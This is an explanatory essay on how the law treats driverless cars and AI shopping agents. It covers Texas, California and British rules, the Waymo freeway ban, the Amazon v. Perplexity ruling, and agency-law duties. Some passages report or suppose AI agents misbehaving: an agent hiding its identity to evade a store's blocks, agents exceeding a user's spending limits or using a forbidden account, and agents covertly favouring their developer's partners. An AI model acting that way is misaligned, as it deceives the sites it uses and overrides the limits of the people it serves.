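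After a crash, a human driver in Florida must give information and help the injured. A Florida Senate bill analysis describes an exemption from these duties for fully autonomous vehicles. The enacted version applies if the owner, or someone acting for the owner, promptly reports the crash to the police, or if the car can alert them itself. Calling the police is a fair substitute for exchanging names and may well bring an ambulance, but it does not provide anyone at the scene to help the injured in the meantime.

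Texas made a similar change more carefully. Its 2017 law treated the owner of the driving system as the operator, but only for judging compliance with traffic law, and treated the software as licensed. Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) removed both provisions. The software is now the operator, and the car needs no licence or licensed human. However, any ticket goes to the car's owner or, if the car runs under a state authorization, to the company holding that authorization. Texas Transportation Code's *Vehicle Operators* (2026) dates the change to September 1, 2025.

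So Texas made the machine the operator instead of a person, but ensured that a person or company would still receive the ticket. The rule about who receives the ticket has more practical effect than the change of operator, because a company running robotaxis on its own software would face much the same fines if the legislature had left the system's owner as operator. The rule suits a company better than a private owner, though. Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* explains that individually owned cars in personal use need no authorization, so if such a car runs a red light on its way to collect somebody from work, the owner gets the ticket despite not having driven the car and being unable to fix its software.

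The Texas rule on crashes is odder because, read literally, it may impose duties on the car itself. It requires "the automated motor vehicle", a person acting on its behalf or any human driver to comply with the state's chapter on collisions, which includes stopping, giving information and helping the injured. A robotaxi can stop and can take an injured person to hospital, but someone else would have to lift them in. The phrase "a person on behalf of" presumably matters more in practice, because it allows the company to send staff or deal with the police by phone.

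In Texas, a company that carries passengers or goods for business without a human driver must hold state authorization. Operating without it is a crime, and each day is a separate offence. The state can restrict or withdraw the authorization if a car is unsafe and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury, but must first give the company a reasonable time to fix the fault and certify that it has done so. This is more lenient than what a dangerous human driver can expect, which makes sense because software with the fault removed is, in the relevant respect, a different driver.

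### California's missing box

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them, according to 6abc's *Waymo driverless car pulled over in northern California for making illegal U-turn* (2025). They stopped the car and found no driver to cite. Their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", they wrote in a post quoted in Rapid City Post's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn*, and state law required them to issue citations for moving violations to drivers or operators.

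California did define an operator when nobody was in the driver's seat: it was the person who engaged the technology, much as in Florida's old rule. That might work for a commuter who presses a button and climbs into the back. It helps a patrol officer much less with a fleet car that has been carrying passengers all evening, because the person who engaged the system may be a depot employee who had nothing to do with the U-turn.

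Parking tickets don't raise this problem, because the city can pursue the registered owner without asking who parked. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) reports that the company received 8,309 tickets in San Francisco, worth $957,008, between January 2025 and mid-July 2026. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes one of the cars driving around the city with a ticket still stuck to its windshield. Cities can fine a robotaxi company, but it is less clear whether the fines change much, since the average is about $115 and the company was still getting more than a hundred tickets a week.

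Assembly Bill 1777, which California passed in 2024, created a notice that police can issue for moving violations by driverless cars. Under California's *Vehicle Code section 38752* (2025), an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule may issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" that gives the alleged violation, the time and place, and the licence plate. The California Department of Motor Vehicles memo *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets July 1, 2026 as the starting date and explains the procedure. The officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, and then leaves it in the car with the registration papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. The company must send it to the department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous.

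This notice is more like a record of an incident than a ticket. The section sets no fine, creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and lets the company dispute what happened. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV announced that police could now "cite" companies, which makes the notice sound more like a penalty than it is. According to a department statement quoted by The Washington Times (2026), the department investigates, decides whether the company has to fix anything, and may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the company cannot do so.

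The procedure also relies on the company to give the department evidence against itself. A company that withholds a notice risks its permit, which is a strong deterrent, but it would have been simpler for the police to send the department a copy directly. The number of notices will also be hard to interpret, because it depends on how many officers think the paperwork is worth doing when no fine follows.

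Other new duties suit a fleet better than a human driver. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local officials can also declare an area off limits by electronic message, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Officials therefore don't need a police officer at the scene to direct these cars by hand, as they would with human drivers.

### The freeway ban on Waymo

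Until April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles could sanction driverless car companies only by suspending or revoking their permits, and it had done so to just two companies, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. One was Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business. When Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections in August 2023, the department did not want to shut the company down, so it negotiated a voluntary 50 percent cut in the fleet. That October, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. Cruise lost its permit after claims that it had misrepresented the crash to the department, and never got it back. The 2026 rules let the department limit a company's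 fleet size, operating hours, area or types of road.

The department used that last power on November 11, when it barred Waymo from California's freeways. On November 5, three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Days later, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective steps, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo replied that nobody was hurt at the Highway 101 closure and that its cars hit nothing there.

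The California DMV's freeway ban applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where it had offered freeway rides, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reported that the cars were still running on city streets, giving more than half a million rides a week.

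A sanction on the permit holder fits this kind of driver better than a ticket. When a human driver enters roadworks by mistake, the officer has little reason to expect the next driver to do the same. Waymo's cars share software, so a fault in one is probably present in the rest, as the three cars in the same closure suggest. The ban covers every car that might repeat the mistake, without treating any of them as a wrongdoer.

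The freeway ban also affects trips that would have gone well. Fortune reported Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that advantage holds on freeways, the ban could put some passengers into more dangerous cars. But a good overall record does not entitle a human to drive through a construction site, and Waymo's careful driving elsewhere does little to protect the workers there. The department's more limited power is useful in this situation. Under the old rules, it would have had to choose between negotiating with Waymo and threatening to take its cars off every street in the state.

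### Britain divides the driver's role

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 grew out of a review by the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland. It leaves a person in the car with the driver's duties they can still perform and reassigns the others, without making the software a driver. Before a car can use the scheme, the government must authorise it as able to drive itself safely and legally. The safety standard must be at least that of "careful and competent human drivers".

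Each authorised car has an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives itself. Some cars will also have a "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to take control but is not controlling the car while the system is engaged. A robotaxi, or any other car that can complete a journey without a user-in-charge, needs a licensed operator to oversee it.

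Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway at 80 miles per hour, ten over the limit, while its owner reads in the driver's seat. The owner is the user-in-charge and commits no speeding offence, because the Act gives a user-in-charge immunity for how the car drives itself. The self-driving entity does not get a speeding ticket either, but regulators can order it to correct the problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. As in California, a regulator deals with the company when its software speeds, but the Act allows fines as well as restrictions.

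The owner still has to insure the car. If it crashes while driving itself, an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, generally makes the insurer pay the victims, who do not have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. For a robotaxi, the business running the service would need the insurance.

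The owner is also responsible for a child's seat belt. British law makes the driver responsible for ensuring that children under 14 are belted, and the immunity does not cover duties unrelated to how the car moves. This split is sensible because the owner, unlike the manufacturer, can reach the buckle. A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so the old seat-belt rule has no driver to apply to. Software can detect an open buckle and prevent the car from setting off, but an adult still has to fasten it, and further rules will have to settle whether that duty falls on a parent, the operator or someone else.

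The handover is a difficult point in the British scheme. A car with a user-in-charge can signal that the person must take over, and once the time allowed has run out, the immunity ends and the person is liable like any other driver. Because they may have to take over, the user-in-charge must stay fit to drive and cannot rely on the car to get home drunk. If the warning is too short, or the person has been absorbed in a film for an hour, the law may hold them responsible for a situation the software created. Assigning liability fairly therefore depends on the design of the warning and on reliable records of who was in control at each second.

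American deeming clauses avoid some of this complexity, mostly by postponing the hard cases. Britain's approach takes longer. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with small pilots before then.

### A robotaxi meets a delivery robot

On December 27, 2024, a Waymo car turning right in West Hollywood, California, hit a Serve Robotics sidewalk delivery robot. TechCrunch described a video in which the robot crosses the street at night, reaches the curb, backs up a little and heads for the ramp. Waymo told TechCrunch that its car braked hard and hit the robot at about four miles per hour. Neither machine appeared to be damaged.

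In Florida, the car would have had to stop for a robot crossing with the walk signal. California had no statewide law on personal delivery devices at the time and left them largely to cities, which allowed them by permit. The state's Vehicle Code defines a pedestrian as a person on foot or using certain devices, so the robot did not qualify. The code's definition of a vehicle, like the Uniform Vehicle Code's, is broad enough to cover the robot. A city permit could let the robot use the sidewalk but probably could not give it a pedestrian's priority over a turning car under state law.

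That would leave two vehicles with nobody in either, and someone would again have to be identified as the driver of each, even if that person had done nothing wrong. For the Waymo, California's definition pointed to whoever had engaged the system. For the robot, the best candidate might have been a remote worker, since Serve has staff who help its robots with crossings.

Waymo also told TechCrunch that its software had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object. That description seems accurate, and it makes sense for a car to be more careful around living things. But it does not settle which of the two should have yielded. A car that yields only to living things might comply with the law in West Hollywood but break it at a crosswalk in Miami.

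## Treating the AI agent's acts as its user's

Legislators had to decide what a delivery robot or a driverless car was in law, because someone has to yield and someone has to get the ticket. One view is that an AI agent that shops online needs no legal category, just as a web browser needs none, because whatever it does on a website is its user's act. Perplexity, whose browser includes a shopping assistant, made this argument when Amazon sued it. In August 2026, Perplexity won the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents and hacking law.

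### The browser comparison

*Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes the comparison Perplexity used in court. When a customer opens Amazon in Apple's Safari browser and Safari fills in her address and payment details at the checkout, nobody would say that Apple had visited Amazon. An AI agent that also finds the product and presses the buy button does more of the work, but the customer still asked for the product and pays for it.

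The comparison draws on the ordinary idea that people may usually have someone or something else do what they may do themselves. A customer who wants to check her past orders can look them up, ask her son to, or leave it to a program, and the store shows her account the same page each time. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), one of several filed by outside groups in the case, makes this point about journalists and researchers, who use automated tools to study large websites. It argues that most such tools do nothing that a person could not do by hand, and it quotes an earlier ruling that compared automated data collection to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes. The argument weakens as the number of pages grows, since a program that loads a million pages burdens a website in a way no note-taker could, but one customer's shopping puts far less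 load on the site.

Another question is who should choose the software. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), joined by Firefox maker Mozilla, objected to giving companies "veto power" over how the public reaches information on their websites. Wu groups AI agents with password managers, browser extensions and accessibility tools. If a store could make it unlawful to visit with software it dislikes, it could ban a price-comparison tool because the tool helps customers find lower prices elsewhere. Perplexity accused Amazon of something similar, arguing that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with ads, according to Atkins (2026) in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*.

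### How Comet shops on Amazon

EFF's brief divides Perplexity's browser, Comet, into an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an optional AI agent called the Assistant that works inside the browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers that work out what the Assistant should do next.

Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find her a desk lamp on Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot of her browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as to type "desk lamp" into the search box. The Assistant does so, and her browser requests the results page from Amazon, just as it would if she had typed the words. The Assistant then takes a screenshot of the new page, and the process repeats until the lamp is in the basket. On this account, Amazon's computers exchange data only with hers. EFF adds that her password stays on her device, as does the cookie Amazon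 uses to recognize her as logged in, much as it would in Chrome or Firefox.

The browser comparison therefore describes the connection accurately, but it describes the decisions less accurately, because Safari fills in details that the customer saved earlier, while Perplexity's servers determine where the Assistant clicks. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions belonged to Perplexity because Perplexity's servers sent it instructions for navigating the store.

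### The injunction

According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when a customer had switched on the Assistant and so let Amazon block it. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025.

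It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California statute. EFF says Congress passed the federal act's forerunner in 1984 with *WarGames* in mind, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military supercomputer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The act now protects any computer used in interstate commerce, which certainly includes Amazon's. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company bringing a civil claim must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, or beyond what was authorized, obtained information that way, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The same conduct can also be a crime.

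On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case proceeds. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had refused Perplexity permission, and that the customers' permission could not replace Amazon's.

Her main authority was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a rival social network. With Facebook users' permission, it accessed their data and caused messages to go out on Facebook, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their pages, and from Facebook, "which stored this data on its physical servers". Wu compares a company in this position to a friend whom the user sends to a shop,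 but whom the shopkeeper can still turn away.

The Ninth Circuit paused Judge Chesney's order before it took effect, so Comet could keep shopping during the appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). At the hearing in June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the ban (Riley, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*, 2026).

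### "A tool, not a person"

On August 4, a three-judge panel considered whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all, before asking whether it had permission. The court in *Power Ventures* had skipped that first question. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the panel's opinion, took his definition from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case in which "access" meant entering a computer system or a part of one. Under that definition, the panel had to decide who had entered Amazon's computers.

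The court ruled out the Assistant first. The act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and federal law defines that word to include individuals and companies, but not software. The court wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity, as a company, could be a "whoever", but its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. They received screenshots and sent back instructions, which did not by itself count as access. That left the user, who had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help.

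Calling the Assistant a tool rather than a person doesn't settle who was using it. The user chose the task and Perplexity's servers chose the clicks, so both were arguably using it. The court decided it was the user, largely because of the route the data took.

That reasoning also let the Ninth Circuit distinguish *Power Ventures*, where Power's own systems had caused Facebook messages to be sent without passing through a user's machine, and the judges had assumed access without discussing it. By contrast, in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a district court found that a browser extension did not access Meta's servers when it passively collected data Meta had already sent to users' computers. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the Assistant did more than the extension. But Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that the two were alike in the respect that mattered to the court, because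 neither company's servers contacted the platform's.

The judges also considered the act's purpose, much as Fuller would have wanted. Congress had aimed it at break-ins, and they thought that treating Comet's activity as a break-in would be a "novel interpretation far afield" from that purpose. Because the act is a criminal statute, they applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. They also worried that if Perplexity was breaking in, customers who merely asked Comet to buy a lamp might be guilty of conspiring with the company or helping it.

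The court's reasoning is less convincing on California's statute, under which it also held that the user was the relevant person. That law covers people who cause access as well as those who gain it, and defines access to include "causing input to" a computer. Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions on what to click, and the clicks sent input to Amazon's computers, so the company seems to be at least one cause of the access. A better argument for the court's holding is that the statute focuses on hacking and tampering, which does not describe somebody shopping through her own account.

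Amazon also had to show that it would suffer harm money could not repair. It argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or product. The court replied that shoppers would blame the Assistant they had chosen, and it found limited evidence of a security risk. It concluded that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

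### What the court left open

"We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote. They decided only that, on the evidence so far, Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its servers. They did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. They also left open tort claims (civil claims for wrongs other than breach of contract). Amazon might, for example, claim trespass to chattels, which is interference with someone's property, here its servers. A court might rule differently on a developer that has more control over its AI agent or whose servers contact the website directly. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

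That footnote could matter a great deal. Ropes & Gray recall the dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on hacking law in 2022. Later that year the district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider on August 18, and the court refused on September 10. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later. The new complaint relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of falsely telling the appeals court that its servers did not contact Amazon's store directly. If Amazon can prove that they did, the August ruling loses its main factual support.

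### The same errand on different machines

A rule that depends on the route of the data is also fragile because many AI agents do not run on the user's computer. OpenAI, for example, says that its ChatGPT agent works on its own virtual computer. If the user asks such an agent for the same lamp, the request reaches Amazon from the developer's data centre, and the developer cannot rely on the fact that saved Perplexity. The law firm WSGR advises developers to avoid such direct connections.

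Moving the AI agent to the developer's servers doesn't seem to make the shopping any less the user's act. She made the same request and used the same account. In *Cablevision*, a similar copyright case about a company that stored customers' television recordings on its own equipment, the court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. The move does change the risks, since the developer's machines now hold a logged-in session that the developer could use for other things. That is a reason to watch what the developer does with the session, but it doesn't show that the developer did the shopping.

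### Acting overnight

Suppose the user tells the AI agent to buy the lamp if the price falls below $40, and it does so at three in the morning while she is asleep. The purchase is still hers, much as a standing order at a bank is hers, because she chose the lamp, the store and the price.

A vaguer instruction makes it harder to treat the AI agent's act as the user's. If she asks the agent to keep her home office supplied, and three weeks later it opens an account with a wholesaler she has never heard of, she started the process but didn't choose the website or know the agent would visit it. The federal act requires intentional access. Wu argues that because AI systems don't have intentions as humans do, the intention must belong to a person, and attributes it to the user whose task the agent was running. That works for the $40 lamp, but perhaps nobody intended to access the wholesaler's site.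 Perplexity argued, according to MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026), that building a browser and responding automatically to prompts isn't intentional access either. So it may be that nobody has broken the hacking law, which is an acceptable result for a criminal statute but gives the wholesaler little help.

The Ninth Circuit did not have to decide whether a wholly independent agent's acts would count as its user's, because it found that the Assistant relied on the user's direction and could not work wholly independently. Greater independence would weaken the claim that the user acted. The software still would not be a person, so a court that did not treat the user as the actor would probably turn to the developer.

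### Ignoring the user's limits

The view is hardest to defend when an AI agent disobeys its user. Suppose the user tells the agent to spend no more than $40 and not to use her work account, and it uses that account to buy a lamp for $120. Saying that she bought the lamp is a fiction, since she did what she could to prevent it. The browser comparison no longer helps, because people expect a browser to go to the address they typed and would call it broken if it went to another.

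The law may still have reason to treat the purchase as the user's act for some purposes. The store saw a valid login and had no way of knowing about the $40 limit. Whether she must pay for the lamp depends on the rules about authority to make contracts, and she might be able to recover the money from the developer. But these are decisions about who should bear a loss, and people can make them without believing that the purchase was her act.

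### A presumption of authorization

Wu proposes that, wherever the software runs, courts should presume that an AI agent carrying out its user's task shares her authorization to use the website. A platform could overcome the presumption by showing that a particular access served the developer's own purposes. For example, a developer that used the lamp buyer's login to copy her order history into its own shopping database would itself need permission.

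Earlier cases give the proposal some support. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), a support company used automated tools to download Oracle's materials for customers who had licences to them, although Oracle's terms prohibited that method. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not violate California's computer-access law, because the downloading itself was generally permitted. In *Van Buren*, a police sergeant searched a licence-plate database in return for money, against his department's policy. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to run the search. Wu reasons that if a forbidden purpose does not turn a permitted entry into hacking, using software the site's owner dislikes should not either.

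This approach handles the lamp bought from a data centre better than the Ninth Circuit's. It is harder to apply when the errand serves two parties, as when an AI agent buys a lamp that suits the user perfectly from a seller that pays the developer a commission. Amazon would also struggle to tell whose errand it was, because it never sees the user's instruction. Wu acknowledges this, and answers that platforms can examine the requests that reach their servers and get the rest through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence. Amazon could realistically do this, but it would be expensive for a small shop.

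The $120 lamp shows another limit of the presumption. Nobody wanted the lamp, so the developer was not pursuing an aim of its own, and the presumption would apparently still cover the purchase if the user could lawfully have used that account herself. This is sensible as a rule about hacking, because making a mistake is different from breaking in. But the rule is about who should count as an intruder, and it mostly leaves open who acted.

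### The platforms' objections

Amazon's first argument for control is security. In its petition for reconsideration, summarized by MLex (2026), it warned of "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" entering secure systems, and argued that website owners are best placed to guard against them. The argument has some merit, because a store cannot inspect every developer's software, and a fault in a popular AI agent could affect thousands of accounts before any customer noticed. The court found little evidence of such a danger from Comet, but its finding rested on a record from the start of a lawsuit, so it is weak reassurance about AI agents in general. A better reply to Amazon is that stores can protect themselves without hacking law, by limiting or blocking automated traffic and by closing accounts.

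Those defences work only if the store can recognize an AI agent, so concealment is Amazon's best argument. Wu describes an allegation that Comet disguised itself after Amazon tried to block it. He argues that the customers' logins were still valid and Amazon objected only to their software, so the block was a terms-of-service rule "dressed in code". The Supreme Court has not decided whether such a barrier counts under the federal act.

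Perplexity had an obvious reason to conceal its AI agent, which would have been shut out if it had identified itself, but that doesn't justify the concealment. Stores have good reasons to want to know whether a person is looking at the page, such as stopping bots from buying up scarce stock. Signed identification would let an AI agent prove who runs it, but someone would still have to decide whether the store must let it in.

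Amazon also says that a business should be able to choose how it sells. Its spokesperson, quoted by Constantin, compared AI shopping services to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison fits a service that takes orders under its own name better than it fits Comet, whose users shop through their own Amazon accounts. Perplexity's lawyers gave a less flattering explanation of Amazon's objection on the podcast Law Disrupted, saying that an AI agent may bypass Amazon's advertising and its attempts to sell customers something extra. Both explanations can be true, but while a shop may promote its goods, customers have never had a duty to look at the promotions.

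Wu points to Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature, which completes purchases on other retailers' websites for Amazon's customers. The feature shows that a large platform may want AI agents kept out of its own store while sending them into other people's. It doesn't refute Amazon's argument, because Amazon could consistently stay away from any retailer that asked it to. Some companies are already agreeing on terms for AI agents instead of keeping them out. Shopify, which runs online stores for merchants, has built a way for AI agents to find products and check out.

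After Perplexity's victory, Amazon can no longer rely on a hacking statute, at least against products built like Comet. For now, though, Amazon and other platforms can still block any agent they can detect. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, an AI agent from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, though Meta had said at the launch that Muse could not see passwords.

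### Clearing the developer may expose the user

If the user is the one who accessed Amazon, she may also be the one Amazon can pursue. The law professor Eric Goldman raised this in his comments on *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), a guest post on his blog. He asked what happens to Perplexity's users if Perplexity itself isn't liable. The court had worried about making users accomplices to a crime by Perplexity. It avoided this by treating them as the ones who accessed Amazon, but it didn't decide whether their access was authorized.

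A hacking claim against an ordinary customer would probably fail. She has a valid account, and after *Van Buren*, breaking rules about how she uses it looks like a poor basis for a federal offence. Her position would be worse if Amazon had closed her account and she sent the AI agent in through another one. A contract claim is the more immediate risk, because she agreed to Amazon's terms, while Perplexity may be able to argue that it did not. Muse users saw a notice that an unauthorized AI agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

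Goldman sees that if websites can enforce any condition they like, people will have to check every site's terms before using ordinary software on it, and some will break those terms by accident. But he also recognizes that Amazon had made its wishes clear, and that website operators need some power to exclude, at least to fend off attacks. He expects them to claim more of that power than they need.

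He also doubts that developers are as safe from liability as the ruling suggests. In 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers quickly buy seats for popular events. On Goldman's reading, the brokers ran the software themselves, while RMG helped by relaying their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. If the user is always the one who acts, Ticketmaster should perhaps have sued only the brokers. Goldman suggests that the cases may be consistent if a developer becomes responsible once it gives users enough help. But nobody knows how much is enough, and finding out would take expensive lawsuits with inconsistent results.

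Amazon's terms already let it close the accounts of customers who use AI agents against its rules. Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon had closed the account of anyone using Comet, and a store has an obvious reason not to punish people trying to buy from it. But a customer who did lose her account would be punished for Perplexity's decision not to identify the Assistant, which she had no part in and may not have known about.

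## Treating the AI agent as a legal agent

When an AI agent overspends against its user's orders, the shop still expects to be paid. Courts have long handled the same problem with human go-betweens through agency law, the rules they developed to decide when a deal that one person makes binds another. Applying these rules to AI agents would make the user a principal and give the software something like the position of a legal agent. This would explain why the user sometimes has to pay for a purchase she forbade, without pretending that she made it herself.

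### How one person comes to act for another

American courts often look to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang 2026) breaks the Restatement's definition of agency into four elements. The principal shows that she wants the agent to act, the agent acts on her behalf, she has the right to control him, and he agrees or simply does the job. The control can be loose. A principal who never gives a second instruction still has the right to give one, and a client counts as controlling her lawyer even though she leaves the legal judgment to him.

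An agent's "actual authority" covers what the principal told him to do and whatever he reasonably takes that to include. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who hands her assistant a document at three in the afternoon and says it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. He sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the post office $75. He probably had authority to do this, because she stressed the urgency and didn't mention the price. In a similar example from Riedl and Desai's earlier paper, the boss sets a limit of $100, so an assistant who spends $150 owes her the extra $50.

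The assistant also owes his principal loyalty and care. Loyalty means putting her interests ahead of his own, so if she sends him to buy widgets for $10,000 and he finds them for $9,000, he can't keep the difference. Care means being as competent as people who do that kind of work normally are. In return, she must cover the costs he runs up while acting within his authority, including legal costs.

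### A $1,900 ticket

Suppose a woman asks her assistant to book her a flight to Denver for under $500, and he buys a non-refundable ticket for $1,900. She finds out a week later, too late to cancel for free. He had no actual authority to buy it. Implied authority would have let him choose the airline or the departure time, but not exceed her explicit price limit.

The airline may still be able to make her pay under a rule called apparent authority. The rule applies only if something she said or did led the airline to reasonably believe that the assistant could buy the ticket. If she had told the airline that he handles her travel, she would owe the $1,900 despite her private limit, because the airline didn't know about it. If he had phoned and said he worked for her, his word would not be enough. If she had sent the airline a copy of her instructions, it could not reasonably have believed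 that he was allowed to spend $1,900.

She can also approve the purchase afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. She might tell the airline that she accepts the ticket, or take the flight knowing what it cost. She has to accept the whole bargain, so she can't keep the seat and offer $500 for it. If she flies without having seen the price, she generally hasn't ratified the purchase, because ratification requires knowing the important facts.

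If the assistant had neither actual nor apparent authority and she does not ratify the purchase, the airline cannot charge her. It can usually pursue the assistant instead, because someone who claims to act for another person implicitly promises that he has permission. If she has to pay because the assistant had apparent authority, she can try to recover her loss from him. Under Riedl and Desai's approach, that loss would be the $1,400 above her limit, though she could reasonably ask for the full $1,900 if she has no use for the flight.

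Now suppose she gives the same instruction to an AI agent, which logs into her airline account and pays with her saved card. Her limit still rules out actual authority. Apparent authority is harder to apply because it protects a belief that a representative has permission, and the airline may think that she is at the keyboard. Agency law does have rules for hidden principals. Desai and Riedl explain that a seller who doesn't know that a principal exists can hold the agent to the contract, because the seller thought it was dealing only with the agent. Here, however, the airline knows the principal's name but doesn't know that an agent is involved. A court would probably still make her pay because she gave the software her login and card, but it would have to stretch the doctrine to do so.

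The doctrine fits better if the AI agent identifies itself as software acting for her. The airline can then treat the login she supplied as her sign that the software has permission to act. If the software also passes on the $500 limit, the airline has no good reason to accept an order for $1,900. This is a practical reason for AI agents to state their limits at checkout. Desai and Riedl point out that sellers' systems could require this information, whereas the law mostly relies on human agents to be honest about their authority.

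The rule on ratification applies easily to AI agents, since it depends on what the user does once she knows the price. But if she neither authorized nor ratified the purchase, the airline has no human assistant to pursue. The user, the airline or the developer has to bear the loss, and ordinary agency rules don't determine which.

### Why the role is attractive

Agency law protects people who deal with representatives. Desai and Riedl note that without that protection, principals could keep the profitable deals their agents made and disown the bad ones, and nobody could safely deal with an agent. The same would happen with AI agents. If a user could cancel any purchase by saying that her software had misunderstood her, she could book a fare and then falsely claim a misunderstanding when the price fell. Airlines would soon refuse such customers or charge them more.

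The duty of loyalty would protect users. Riedl and Desai describe an AI agent that is looking for an item under $500. It finds one for $425 but buys another for $450 because its developer has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, and she may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, developers can steer a shopping agent toward retailers that share revenue with them, through instructions and connections that the user never sees.

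In *Rise of the Knowmebots*, Whitt (2025) uses the security expert Bruce Schneier's term "double agents" for AI agents that appear to work for the user while serving someone else. He wants personal AI agents to operate under established duties of care and loyalty. The law professor Christina Lee, whose work The Regulatory Review summarizes, calls the developers of AI agents "shadow principals". She argues that these developers fall outside agency law's existing categories, so courts have no clear basis for imposing some of the duties that would protect users. She proposes reworking the duty of loyalty to account for them.

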